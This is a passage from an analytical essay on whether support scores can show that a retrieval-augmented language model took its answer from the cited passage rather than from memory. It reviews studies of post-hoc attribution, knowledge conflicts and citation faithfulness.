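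Van Dort and Heuss studied the internal computation that determines whether the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. They ran each question once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one, then copied activations, the numbers the network computes internally, from one run into the other. Although the question was identical in both runs, replacing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. They conclude that citation relies heavily on whether the same name appears in the document and the question. Strengthening the components involved by a fifth recovered over 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on whether the answer was correct.

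Van Dort and Heuss interpret this to mean that a process running parallel to answer generation can produce the citation. Their experiment shows that one can change the citation marker without much effect on the answer's content, but it is weaker evidence that the marker and the content have separate causes. They tested one model with one document at a time and did not map how the model produces the answer, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap.

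The condition about irrelevant documents tests the marker. Wallat and colleagues used it in their own experiment, where they planted words from an answer in other passages, as in the Ledger example. They point out that the test assumes the inserted text does not change where the model looks for its answer. If it does, a marker that moves might accurately reflect a change in what the model used. The condition can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that always answered from memory and was very good at finding the passage that agreed would keep citing the right one, however many irrelevant documents we added.

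### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers who study explanations of model behaviour drew a similar distinction before citations became common. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn against confusing the two, as a judge might when shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation for it. The judge may assume that the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

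They also argue that people should not judge faithfulness by how good an explanation looks, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

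The comparison with citations is close but not exact. A supporting passage not only sounds convincing but also gives the reader a reason to believe the claim, if the passage is reliable. In Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, a citation of a misread passage could be faithful, because the passage did lead to the claim. The definition that Wallat and colleagues use excludes such a citation, because it also requires the passage to support the claim.

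Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would ever be strictly faithful, and called for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem", because different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

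### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Epistemologists draw a corresponding distinction between having good evidence for a belief and holding the belief because of that evidence. They call the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers most often analyse this relation in terms of the reason causing the belief.

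Keith Lehrer's much-discussed example is a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because of a card reading, and later finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. Only faith in the cards overcame the lawyer's wish to believe that the killer had been caught; the argument alone would not have done so. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, while Alvin Goldman found this intuitively wrong. Whichever of them is right, the belief came from the cards, much as a model's answer can come from memory even when its prompt contains a supporting passage.

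A passage can help cause an answer without supplying its content. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone is so rattled at seeing Sylvia that they spill hot tea on their leg and come to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief, but it isn't their evidence for it. Similarly, a model might decline to answer a question closed-book but, given any passage about Finland, answer with the year stored in its weights. Deleting the passage would change the answer, because the model answers only when it has a passage. But if changing the date in the passage left the answer at 1995, that would suggest that the year came from the weights.

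## Why support does not establish use

People who take a high support score to mean that an answer came from a passage are making an inference, usually without spelling it out. For the Finland answer, it goes like this:

1. The accession passage was in the prompt.
2. The passage entails that Finland joined the EU in 1995.
3. The model wrote that Finland joined the EU in 1995.
4. Therefore, the model derived its claim from the passage.

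The conclusion doesn't follow, because all three premises are true when Model A answers from memory, and the conclusion is then false. A log of the prompt shows that the passage was there, a support check shows that it entails the claim, and the answer shows what the model wrote, but none of them shows how the model arrived at the year.

The argument would be valid if we added the premise that whenever a model makes a claim that a passage in its prompt entails, it derived the claim from that passage. Yu and colleagues describe something close to this as the standard assumption in the field: if an output is consistent with the context, the context governed it. But the evaluator was trying to find out whether the model derived its claim from the passage, so the premise assumes the answer.

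### The same score for any process

A support score depends on the question q, the passage P and the claim s:

score = f(q, P, s)

As with Models A and B, a process that reads "1995" in the passage and one that recalls it give f the same inputs, so they get the same score. A lucky guess would get that score too, as would an answer stored from an earlier user's question. This holds whether f is an NLI model, a language-model judge or a panel of five people. A judge model's verdict may vary between runs because of random sampling, but that variation doesn't depend on where the claim came from.

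Worledge and colleagues point out that methods for corroborative attribution, which check whether a source supports an answer, are not designed to explain a model's behaviour.

However, this argument only applies when the model would give the same answer from memory as from the passage. If recalled answers usually disagreed with the retrieved passages, most supported answers would have come from the passages, and a high score would still be good evidence of use. We therefore need to know how often recalled answers agree with the passages.

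### Why memory and passages agree

For well-known facts, a model's answer and a passage on the same subject usually agree because they have a common origin. Many people wrote about Finland joining the EU in 1995, and some of that writing ended up in training data and some in document collections. A model that recalls the year correctly will therefore match the passage, even if the passage had no effect on its answer.

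Retrieval makes agreement more likely, because a good retriever finds passages that state the correct answer. Suppose that recalled answers are correct 90% of the time and that the retrieved passages state the correct answer for 95% of questions. If the two are independent, the passages support at least

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

or roughly 85% of recalled answers. The true overlap is probably higher, since well-known facts are easier both to recall and to retrieve. Even mistakes can match, if a common error appears both in the training data and in a retrieved page.

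Abbas and colleagues note that when a model chooses a citation after writing an answer, the two agree because the model picked the citation to match. If a model recalls "1995" and then looks through five passages for one that gives this year, the cited passage will support the answer whenever any of the five contains it.

### Four combinations of support and use

A passage can support a claim or not, and the model can have used it or not, which gives four combinations.

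| | The model used the passage | The model did not use the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the claim** | Researchers change the passages to say that the first iPhone came out in 1967, and the model answers "June 29, 1967". | The accession passage is in the prompt, and Model A writes "1995" from memory. |
| **The passage does not support the claim** | Model B misreads the accession passage and writes that Norway joined the EU in 1995. | Researchers change the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages, and the model answers "1037". |

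The iPhone and Seljuk answers come from Abbas and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The iPhone answer is false, but the passages support it and the model took the year from them. The Seljuk answer gives the correct date, which the altered passages no longer contained, but cites two of them. The model may have taken the name of the empire's founder, Tughril Beg, from the passages, so "did not use" applies only to the date.

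Wallat and colleagues' diagram of possible citations includes the case in the Norway example, where the model used a passage that doesn't support the claim.

A support check shows whether a passage supports an answer, but not whether the model read the answer in the passage or recalled it from memory. The check will seem to detect use if nearly all the answers in a test are either supported and read or unsupported and recalled. The test of Ragas on events after ChatGPT's training cut-off was probably close to this. Supported answers from memory are much harder to notice than unsupported ones, since nothing is wrong with the text.

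### How much a pass should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model read an answer from the passage, given that the passage supports it:

P(read | supported) = P(read) · P(supported | read) / P(supported)

where

P(supported) = P(read) · P(supported | read) + P(recalled) · P(supported | recalled)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 600 of which it read from the passages and 400 of which it recalled. These numbers are invented, and they ignore answers that drew on both. The passages support 95% of the answers the model read from them, and it misread the passages for the rest. The table compares the results if the passages support 85% of the recalled answers, as they might for famous facts, and if they support only 10%.

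| | Read | Recalled, if 85% have support | Recalled, if 10% have support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 570 | 340 | 40 |
| Not supported | 30 | 60 | 360 |

With the famous facts, 910 answers pass the support check, and the model took 570 of them, or about 63%, from the passage. The probability that an answer came from the passage was 60% before the check, so passing barely raises it. With the less familiar facts, 610 answers pass, and the model took 570 of them, or about 93%, from the passage.

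The scorer and the model's reading skill are the same in both cases. Only the rate at which recalled answers agree with the passages differs. A likelihood ratio measures the effect of this difference by dividing the support rate among read answers by the rate among recalled ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass is no evidence of use. The ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1, for the famous facts and 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, for the others.

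A failed check is more informative than a pass in the famous-facts case. Of the 90 answers that fail, the model took 30 from the passage and got them wrong, so a failure lowers the probability that the model used the passage from 60% to 33%.

When the ratio is close to 1, the result stays close to our starting assumption. If the model had read only 20% of its answers from the passages, a pass on a famous fact would raise the probability that it read that answer to about 22%. We can't get the starting figure from the support score either. The famous-facts system scores 91% overall, but so would a system that read every answer from the passages and got 9% of them wrong.

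### Private, recent and invented facts

Support is good evidence of use when the model is unlikely to produce the claim without the passage. This is usually true of facts that are private, too recent for the training data, or invented for a test.

In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how models answer questions about famous and invented facts. They took questions from three public benchmarks and had a language model replace the people, places and other entities in the questions, answers and passages with made-up ones of the same type. Without any passages, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31% to 82% of the original questions correctly, depending on the model and the benchmark, but only 1% to 17% of the altered ones. The highest figures were for a multiple-choice benchmark, where guessing helps. The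 samples were small, with at most 100 questions per benchmark. The low scores on altered questions are also partly a result of the procedure, which discarded any new question that a model answered correctly in any of three attempts without passages, but this filtering is appropriate for testing whether a system reads its passages.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5's closed-book accuracy was 50% on the original questions and 1.4% on the altered ones. If passages in the invented example supported recalled answers at those rates, a pass would raise the probability that the answer came from reading from 60% to 74% for the original questions and to 99% for the altered ones. The 74% is probably too high, because a model that has passages is likely to answer from memory mainly when its memory is good.

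Liu and colleagues also tested the models with the correct supporting passages in the prompt. GPT-5's accuracy on HotpotQA was 84% for the original questions but only 43% for the altered ones, although the alterations were meant to keep the reasoning equally difficult. One explanation is that GPT-5 had partly used memory to answer the original questions, even with the right passages in the prompt. But swapping the names may also have made some passages harder to follow, so the whole drop can't be attributed to memory.

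*EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers private facts, with more than 500,000 questions about emails from employees of the energy company Enron. Without retrieval, accuracy was below 5%, while on popular benchmarks it can exceed 60%. Here, too, the researchers selected for low accuracy, keeping a question only if neither of two language models could answer it without the email.

Facts that are private or recent now can end up in a model's training data later. US regulators published the Enron emails in 2003, so developers could include them in training data. A company might also train a model on its own documents. When Ryan and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights on 10,000 of their questions and answers, the best version could answer 79% of differently worded questions without retrieving anything. Recent events end up in the training data of later models, and so do benchmarks,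 which Liu and colleagues call "benchmark aging". A support score that was good evidence of use for one model may therefore be poor evidence for its successor, even if the questions, passages and scorer are unchanged.

Passages still clearly affect models' answers about famous facts. The model that Abbas and colleagues tested usually followed the altered passages even when it could recall the original value. Ryan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B trivia questions with either the right document or a random one. The model did worse than with no document unless the document was the right one about 85% of the time, so the wrong documents must have kept it from giving some answers that it could have recalled. But a support score is a poor way to find out which answers the passages affected.

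### Other reasons to infer use

There are several ways to defend the inference from support to use, and some of them add real evidence.

Many prompts tell the model to answer only from the passages. If the model followed that instruction, any supported answer came from them. The instruction is some evidence of use, because it probably raises the share of answers that come from the passages. The size of that increase depends on how often the model follows the instruction, which a support score doesn't measure.

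Bal and Puhan used such a prompt in their biomedical study, and took the high faithfulness scores as a sign that the instruction suppressed hallucination. But closed-book answers scored even higher on the same metric, so the scores can't show that the model kept to the passages.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) measures one kind of non-compliance, "internal knowledge leakage", which is the probability that a model gives the correct answer when it is told to answer strictly from a context that is insufficient. Apart from the occasional lucky guess, such an answer is a sign that the model went beyond the context. But when the context is sufficient, a model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory can write exactly what a compliant model would write.

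An instruction to use a source may even make answers recalled from training look more like that source. *According to* (2023) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was told, for example, to use only information attributable to Wikipedia, but was given no passages. The overlap between its wording and Wikipedia's stayed about the same or increased, depending on the instruction. If an instruction also raises the share of recalled answers that the passages support, then finding that a passage supports an answer is weaker evidence that the model used the passage.

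An exact match in wording is often better evidence of use than support is. Many sentences can express the same fact, so if an answer repeats a long and unusual sentence from the passage, coincidence is very unlikely. The model could still have memorised the sentence in training instead of taking it from the passage, which does happen with widely copied text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Most of their attempts with other books produced far less, usually 10% or under.

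Models can also learn to quote from memory. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, had a small Llama 2 model write several answers to each question, then trained it to prefer the ones that quoted Wikipedia more. They measured quotation as the share of 25-character strings in an answer that also appear in a copy of Wikipedia:

quotation score = matching strings / all strings

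The average score rose from 34.9% before this training to 54.5% after it, with no passage in the prompt. The first score was already that high partly because 25 characters is only a few words, and many short phrases are common.

The strength of a verbatim match as evidence of reading therefore depends on how widely the text has been copied. Suppose that 30% of answers read from the passage repeat a long stretch of it, compared with 1% of recalled answers. Starting from 60% again, a match would raise the probability of reading to about 98%. If the passage were so widely copied that 15% of recalled answers also repeated it, the same match would raise the probability only to 75%. These rates are invented, but they show why a match with an internal memo is stronger evidence than a match with a well-known Wikipedia article. A match that included a typing error found only in the retrieved copy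 would be stronger still. Even then, the match is evidence of where the wording came from, and the model may also have known the fact.

People are poor judges of whether a detail is too specific for a model to have remembered. Liu and colleagues give two examples of questions that a model answered correctly without any passage: the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band (Italian-Scottish), and who sang the lowest part in a group called Cosmos. When they replaced the reggae band with an invented one, Mellow Vibes Harmony, the model answered "Unknown".

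A fact's obscurity is some evidence that the model took it from the passage, since models recall rare facts less often than common ones. But asking the model the question closed-book, without the passage, is better than guessing what it knows. Abbas and colleagues compared claims whose value their 7-billion-parameter model could produce closed-book with claims whose value it couldn't. After they altered the passages, the model still gave the original value for 13.2% of the first group and 2.9% of the second. Failing to produce a fact closed-book is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the model will take it from the passage. In six cases, the model gave the original value after the edit even though it hadn't produced it closed-book.

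In the famous-facts example, a stricter scorer would only slightly raise the probability that a passing answer was read from the passage. Suppose a lenient scorer passes every supported answer and half of the unsupported ones. It would pass 585 read answers and 370 recalled ones, so 61% of the passing answers would have been read. A perfect scorer would raise this only to 63%, because 340 of the recalled answers are supported and it would be wrong to fail them.

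A strict check helps with a different problem, where the model adds details that are not in the passages. If the referendum claim in the longer Finland answer fails a strict check, we have reason to suspect that the model supplied it from memory. But that failure doesn't show where the model got the year 1995 in the same answer.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether entailment scores could separate recalled claims from read ones. They ran four entailment models on answers from six language models, and the average AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. They conclude that support checks are structurally unable to detect recall, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

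That reasoning applies to ordinary passages but doesn't explain the researchers' result, because they had changed the disputed value in every passage so that the passages no longer supported the recalled claims. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 35 recalled claims had a cited passage containing the value the model gave, so a perfect scorer would have failed them all. Instead, the main entailment model gave them an average score of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for claims the 7-billion-parameter model had read from the passages. The near-chance result is therefore partly due to these entailment models' poor ability to detect a changed number. A better scorer would have helped in this experiment, but only because the researchers had first changed the passages to no longer match the model's memory.

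## Supported answers that came from the model's memory

In some systems, a model answers the question and a retriever then looks for a source to cite, a design called post-hoc attribution. The cited passage can't have contributed to the answer, because the answer was complete before the system found the passage. We can therefore use these systems to check how often cited passages support answers that didn't come from them.

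### Answers written before the search

In 2022, Bohnet and colleagues used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to build several post-hoc systems, which find a passage to cite after the model has answered. In the best one, PaLM answered questions from Natural Questions with no passage in its prompt. A retriever then searched Wikipedia using both the question and PaLM's answer. From the top 50 paragraphs, the system cited the highest-scoring one that contained the answer.

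Human raters applied the AIS rule to 1,000 of these answers and found that the cited paragraph fully supported 55.6% of them. The figure was 65.5% for the best system that retrieved a passage first and answered from it. The post-hoc system did not rely on its passages at all, but an evaluator who saw only these two scores might conclude that it relied on them just a little less than the other system did.

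PaLM's prompt contained 64 example questions with answers, chosen for their similarity to the question it had to answer. With these examples, 49.5% of its answers matched a reference answer, compared with 39.5% with random ones. Some of the similar examples may have revealed the answer, so some answers may not have come from PaLM's weights.

The researchers also tried other ways of choosing the paragraph, while PaLM's answers stayed the same.

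| How the system chose the paragraph to cite | Answers matching a reference | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|
| Top result from BM25, which matches words | 49.5% | 47.8% |
| Best BM25 result containing the answer | 49.5% | 49.1% |
| Top result from a neural retriever | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Best neural result containing the answer | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| Neural result with the highest entailment score | 49.5% | 59.0% |

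The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the differences among the first three rows may be noise. But support rose by 11 points from the top row to the bottom one because a better search found better paragraphs for the same answers, without changing where those answers came from.

Choosing passages by entailment score had a different effect in the system that retrieved first, raising support from 65.5% to 71.4% and the share of answers matching a reference from 41.1% to 53.3%. This system wrote its answer from the chosen passage, so a different passage could produce a different answer.

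In another design, Bohnet and colleagues trained PaLM to write an answer and the URL of a Wikipedia page, and BM25 then picked a paragraph from that page. Raters found that the paragraph fully supported the answer in 46.0% of cases, although the model had produced both the answer and the URL from its weights.

### Editing the draft and adding citations

A post-hoc system can also change the answer after its search. Bohnet and colleagues describe RARR, a 2022 method that retrieves web content for a text that a language model has written, then edits the text so that the content supports it.

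Suppose a model's draft says that Finland joined the European Union in 1996, and the system retrieves a page that says 1995. The editor corrects the year, so the "1995" in the final text came from the page. If the draft had already said 1995, the editor would have left it alone, and the year in the same final sentence would have come from the model's memory. A support check would give the sentence the same score in both cases, but a log of the edits would show whether the year came from the page.

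Even in the second case, the final text depends partly on the page. The year came from memory, but the editor would presumably have changed it if the page had given a different one.

Other tools change the citations instead. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, used CiteFix, which compares each claim with its cited documents and removes citations that don't support it. This can make the remaining citations more accurate, but it doesn't change whether a claim came from a document or from the model's memory.

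Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared systems that write citations as they answer with systems that add them to a finished text. Nearly all the systems used Llama 3.1 8B. Two expert annotators judged 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. On average, the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the outputs when citations were added afterward and 69% when they were written with the answer.

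Bohnet and colleagues found the reverse order, possibly because the tasks were different. One of the four datasets was FEVER, the fact-checking test, where the post-hoc systems were given a finished claim and only had to find a source for it, while the other systems had to write the statement along with its citation. A high support score for a claim someone else wrote shows the search worked well, but it can't show that the model took the claim from the source.

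Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation as the first choice for high-stakes applications, which may be good advice if the aim is to help readers check claims. But a hospital might also want its system to answer from the current treatment guideline and not from an older version that the model saw in training. Where the two versions agree, a post-hoc citation will look correct without showing the hospital which version the model relied on.

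### Random passages and similar answers

When the passages are in the prompt from the start, we can't use the order of events to infer where an answer came from. One way to investigate is to change the passages and see what happens to the answers.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested a system on ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that need paragraph-length answers. The system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages, and a language model with 486 million parameters wrote the answer. The system led the task's public leaderboard at the time. The researchers then ran it again with random Wikipedia passages in place of the retrieved ones.

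| Measure | Answers written with retrieved passages | Answers written with random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to reference answers (ROUGE-L) | 24.42 | 24.20 |
| Words that also appear in the retrieved passages | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Nouns and numbers found in the retrieved passages but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% |

In the right-hand column, the model never saw the retrieved passages, yet its answers shared almost as many words with them as when it had seen them. Texts on the same subject tend to use the same words. Reddit users' answers overlapped with the passages by 54.1%, slightly more than the system's answers did.

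The similarity scores are weak evidence on their own, because ROUGE-L is a poor measure of answer quality. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation questions, higher than an earlier retrieval system's 16.1. Krishna and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of answers. People preferred the answer written with retrieved passages 40% of the time and the one written with random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. When the system chose its words more freely, people preferred the answer written with random passages, by 37% to 31%.

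The retrieved passages made little difference to the quality of the answers. The main reason is probably that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the model had already learned answers to many of them. The researchers also suspect that the model learned to ignore the passages because they had so little in common with the human-written answers used in training.

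We shouldn't expect such an extreme result from a modern model that hasn't been trained on near-copies of the test questions. Krishna and colleagues also measured shared words rather than support. But their control matters for any comparison between an answer and a passage, because overlap alone doesn't show that the model used the passage. The overlap was 52% for answers written with the passages and 51% for answers written without them.

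### Correct answers when the passages fall short

A model that answers a question correctly when the passages don't contain enough information to answer it may have used its memory. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such cases in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. To label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases.

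Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading models in the study, still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues believe that memory explains most of these answers, since the models could also answer many of the questions without any context. But they list other explanations. A model has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly, and a good chance when asked which of two bands has more members. It may happen to choose the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, or the context may have been wrongly labelled insufficient.

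Some of the answers probably drew on both the passages and the model's memory. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages named the film's actresses but didn't give their roles in the series, so that part of the answer had to come from memory.

These results show that models use their memory even with passages in the prompt, but not that they recall answers the passages support. Passages that entail an answer count as sufficient, so a perfect support check would fail every answer in the insufficient group.

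The same applies to the answers that Cuconasu and colleagues attributed to memory, since they counted only correct answers that were missing from the documents. Both the base and the chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 gave more of these answers when the researchers dropped the instruction to reply "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain the answer.

We still don't know what models do when the passages contain the answer. They might rely on memory just as often, or they might take the answer from the passages whenever they can and use memory only when the passages don't help. The 35% to 62% figure is consistent with both possibilities.

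Joren and colleagues also found that adding passages made models less likely to decline a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the extra answers may have come from the passages. But the researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident, so a model given a passage could answer from memory a question it would otherwise have declined.

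### When the passages agree with memory

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, studied passages that agree with what models know. They split each of 200 Wikipedia articles into 50 short, single-fact statements. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these statements with the prompt "With this information, tell me about [the article's subject]." For longer contexts, they reported that about 70% of the statements in the models' answers were contextual knowledge and about 30% were parametric.

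However, these percentages depend on a support check, in which an NLI-based scorer compared each statement in the answer with the supplied facts. Tao and colleagues counted a statement as contextual if the facts entailed it, and as parametric otherwise. This would be a reasonable way to tell where a statement came from only if the models couldn't have produced the entailed statements from memory.

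Tao and colleagues designed their study so that the same fact could be in both the context and the model's memory. In one example, the context describes the Boeing 717 as a jet airliner with two engines and two columns of seats. GPT-4o's answer repeats this and adds that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. The method counts the two engines as contextual and the passenger capacity as parametric, though both facts may well have been in GPT-4o's memory. Tao and colleagues found that answers written with no context were very similar to the Wikipedia statements, and they used this to confirm that memory and context agreed.

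The 30% figure is therefore closer to a minimum for the role of memory than an estimate of it. Even that minimum is approximate, because a statement can also fail the check if the model misread the context or the scorer made a mistake.

The same problem affects the trend with longer contexts. For Claude 3 Opus, the contextual share rose from 48% with ten statements to 72% with fifty. The model may have relied more on the longer context, but the share could also have risen simply because a longer context contains more of the facts that the model would have stated anyway.

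The experiment does show that the context helped determine which facts the models included, even if many of those facts were already in the models' memory. With no context, the models wrote long answers. When given only a few statements as context, they wrote much shorter answers with far fewer other facts.

Tao and colleagues also tested the models on the university protests of April 2024, which were probably not in their training data. Without context, most models answered that they lacked information about the protests. When given 50 statements as context, their answers mostly followed it. For recent facts like these, a passage that supports an answer is much better evidence that the model used the passage than it is for facts the model could have memorized.

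In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) wanted questions that models got wrong from memory. They first asked each question without its document, then discarded it if the model's answer was correct or was entailed by the document. In the discarded questions, then, the model's memory and the document agreed.

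| Question set | Llama 2 7B: answers that were correct or fitted the document | Mixtral 8x7B: answers that were correct or fitted the document |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 72% | 86% |
| TriviaQA | 67% | 85% |
| Natural Questions | 46% | 61% |
| HotpotQA | 31% | 43% |
| SQuAD | 33% | 43% |
| NewsQA | 18% | 22% |

We calculated these percentages by subtracting the share of conflicting questions that Kortukov and colleagues report from 100%. Mixtral's figure on TriviaQA is close to the 85% in our invented example of famous facts. If Mixtral ignored its documents, most of its answers to SearchQA and TriviaQA would still agree with them. NewsQA asks about particular news articles, so it is a much better test of whether a model uses its documents.

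The table shows how many answers could have come from memory, because the models gave them without seeing any documents. It can't show what the models would have done with the documents in the prompt.

### Evidence that models follow the passage

Several studies suggest that models usually take the answer from a relevant passage, even when they already know it. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, tested this on ATLAS, a model trained together with its retriever. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a context, so the right answer was available from both sources. They then replaced the answer in the context with another of the same type and compared the two contexts using

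Y = log [ P(replacement | context) / P(true answer | context) ]

effect = Y with the changed context − Y with the original context

Suppose the model gives Stockholm a probability of 0.84 and Milan 0.01 with the original context, then 0.02 and 0.95 after we change "Stockholm" to "Milan" in the context. With natural logs, Y goes from about −4.4 to 3.9, an effect of 8.3. If the probabilities had stayed the same, the effect would be 0.

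The change usually shifted ATLAS strongly towards the replacement. Farahani and Johansson found similar results with documents that ATLAS's own retriever had selected. Their example question, "What is the capital of Sweden?", shows how much the exact wording matters.

| What the context states | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| The same, with Milan in place of Stockholm | Milan | 0.95 |
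| Milan became Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |
| Milan became well known, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Milan became well known in Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |

ATLAS copied "Milan" when the context mentioned Sweden and answered "Stockholm" when it didn't. This fits the idea that a model takes its answer from the passage if the passage seems relevant and otherwise answers from memory. In the last row, ATLAS copied from a sentence that doesn't say what the capital of Sweden is, so the passage determined the answer without supporting it.

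This is good evidence against the assumption that a model uses its memory whenever it can. But ATLAS was trained to work with retrieved passages, and Farahani and Johansson caution that other models may behave differently. They also report how far the probabilities moved, but not what share of answers the model recalled.

Kortukov and colleagues found a similar preference for documents in models that had not been trained this way. They gave each model the questions it had got wrong closed-book, each with a real document containing the right answer. The models repeated their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. They didn't always switch to the right answer, though. On average, Llama 2 7B gave the correct answer 77% of the time and a new wrong answer 21% of the time.

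The models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared in the document. One question asked who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the main act and Beyoncé as a guest, but the model kept its remembered answer, Beyoncé. Across the models and question sets, having the remembered answer in the document raised the model's chance of keeping it by 1 to 11 percentage points.

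Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias and think the remembered answer interferes with reading. The bias could be relevant to supported answers, because a recalled answer that the passage supports will usually appear in the passage. Reading and recall might then reinforce each other instead of competing.

But misreading could explain part of the effect. A model with no memory of the event might also pick Beyoncé, because the document mentions her as a performer. It would be very unlikely to make that mistake if the document named only Coldplay.

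In a further test, the researchers added the remembered answer, labelled "Unrelated text", after the document. On SQuAD, Llama 2 7B then kept 12.0% of its wrong answers, up from 0.4%. To be sure that memory caused the increase, we would need to know how often the model repeats an added answer that it doesn't remember.

This study also used questions where the model's memory was wrong. A model's memory of a wrong answer may be weaker than its memory of a correct one it saw many times in training, so the low rates don't measure how often models recall correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model that Abbas and colleagues tested kept 13.2% of the correct values it had learned.

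In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied what determines whether a model follows memory or context. They tested 31 open models with prompts that state something false and then ask about it, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". On average across six kinds of fact, the models gave the remembered answer 24% of the time, with 58% for the official languages of countries and 7% for the founders of companies.

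Some of the figures are low because the models didn't know the answers. The smaller models in two of the families couldn't say who wrote any of the books when the prompt contained no false statement, so they had no remembered answer to give. Larger models knew more and gave the remembered answer more often overall, although this varied between families.

Changing the wording of the prompt changed Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. One version used a question-and-answer format, and another began "Of course, the capital of". On world capitals, further training after the initial stage raised the rate by 41 points for the instruction-tuned Ministral models but lowered it by 10 for Qwen3.

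A single false sentence is not much like a retrieved passage. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced it with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models became more likely to follow the context. That fits the low rates Kortukov and colleagues found with real documents. Still, a model's preference for context isn't fixed, so a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

All of these experiments used passages that contradict the model's memory, so that researchers could tell the two sources apart. In ordinary use, the passage and the memory often agree. A model that switches to "Milan" when the passage is changed may well have taken "Stockholm" from the original passage, but it could also have produced that answer from memory alone.

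### Results from 2026

Studies of newer models haven't settled the question. Michaels and Johnson gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the full text of ten scientific documents per question. They then measured how many of the claims in the answers were supported by the documents, using Ragas with another Claude model as the judge. For comparison, they gave Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, only selected passages.

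| System | Claims that the ten documents support | Claims that the cited documents support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B with filtering and CiteFix | 78.4% | 75.8% |

Michaels and Johnson conclude from the low scores and a manual check of outputs that the two larger models answered mostly from what they had learned in training. This is possible, since claims the documents don't support must have come from somewhere else or from a misreading. But the models were told to combine information from several passages, and Ragas can mark reasonable inferences as unsupported. The test covered only 47 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not calibrated the judge.

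Even if every unsupported claim came from memory, we couldn't tell from the scores where the supported ones came from. About 14% of GPT-5.5's claims had support somewhere in the ten documents but not in the ones it cited. GPT-5.5 may have read these claims in one document and cited another, or recalled them from memory and happened to agree with a document it didn't cite.

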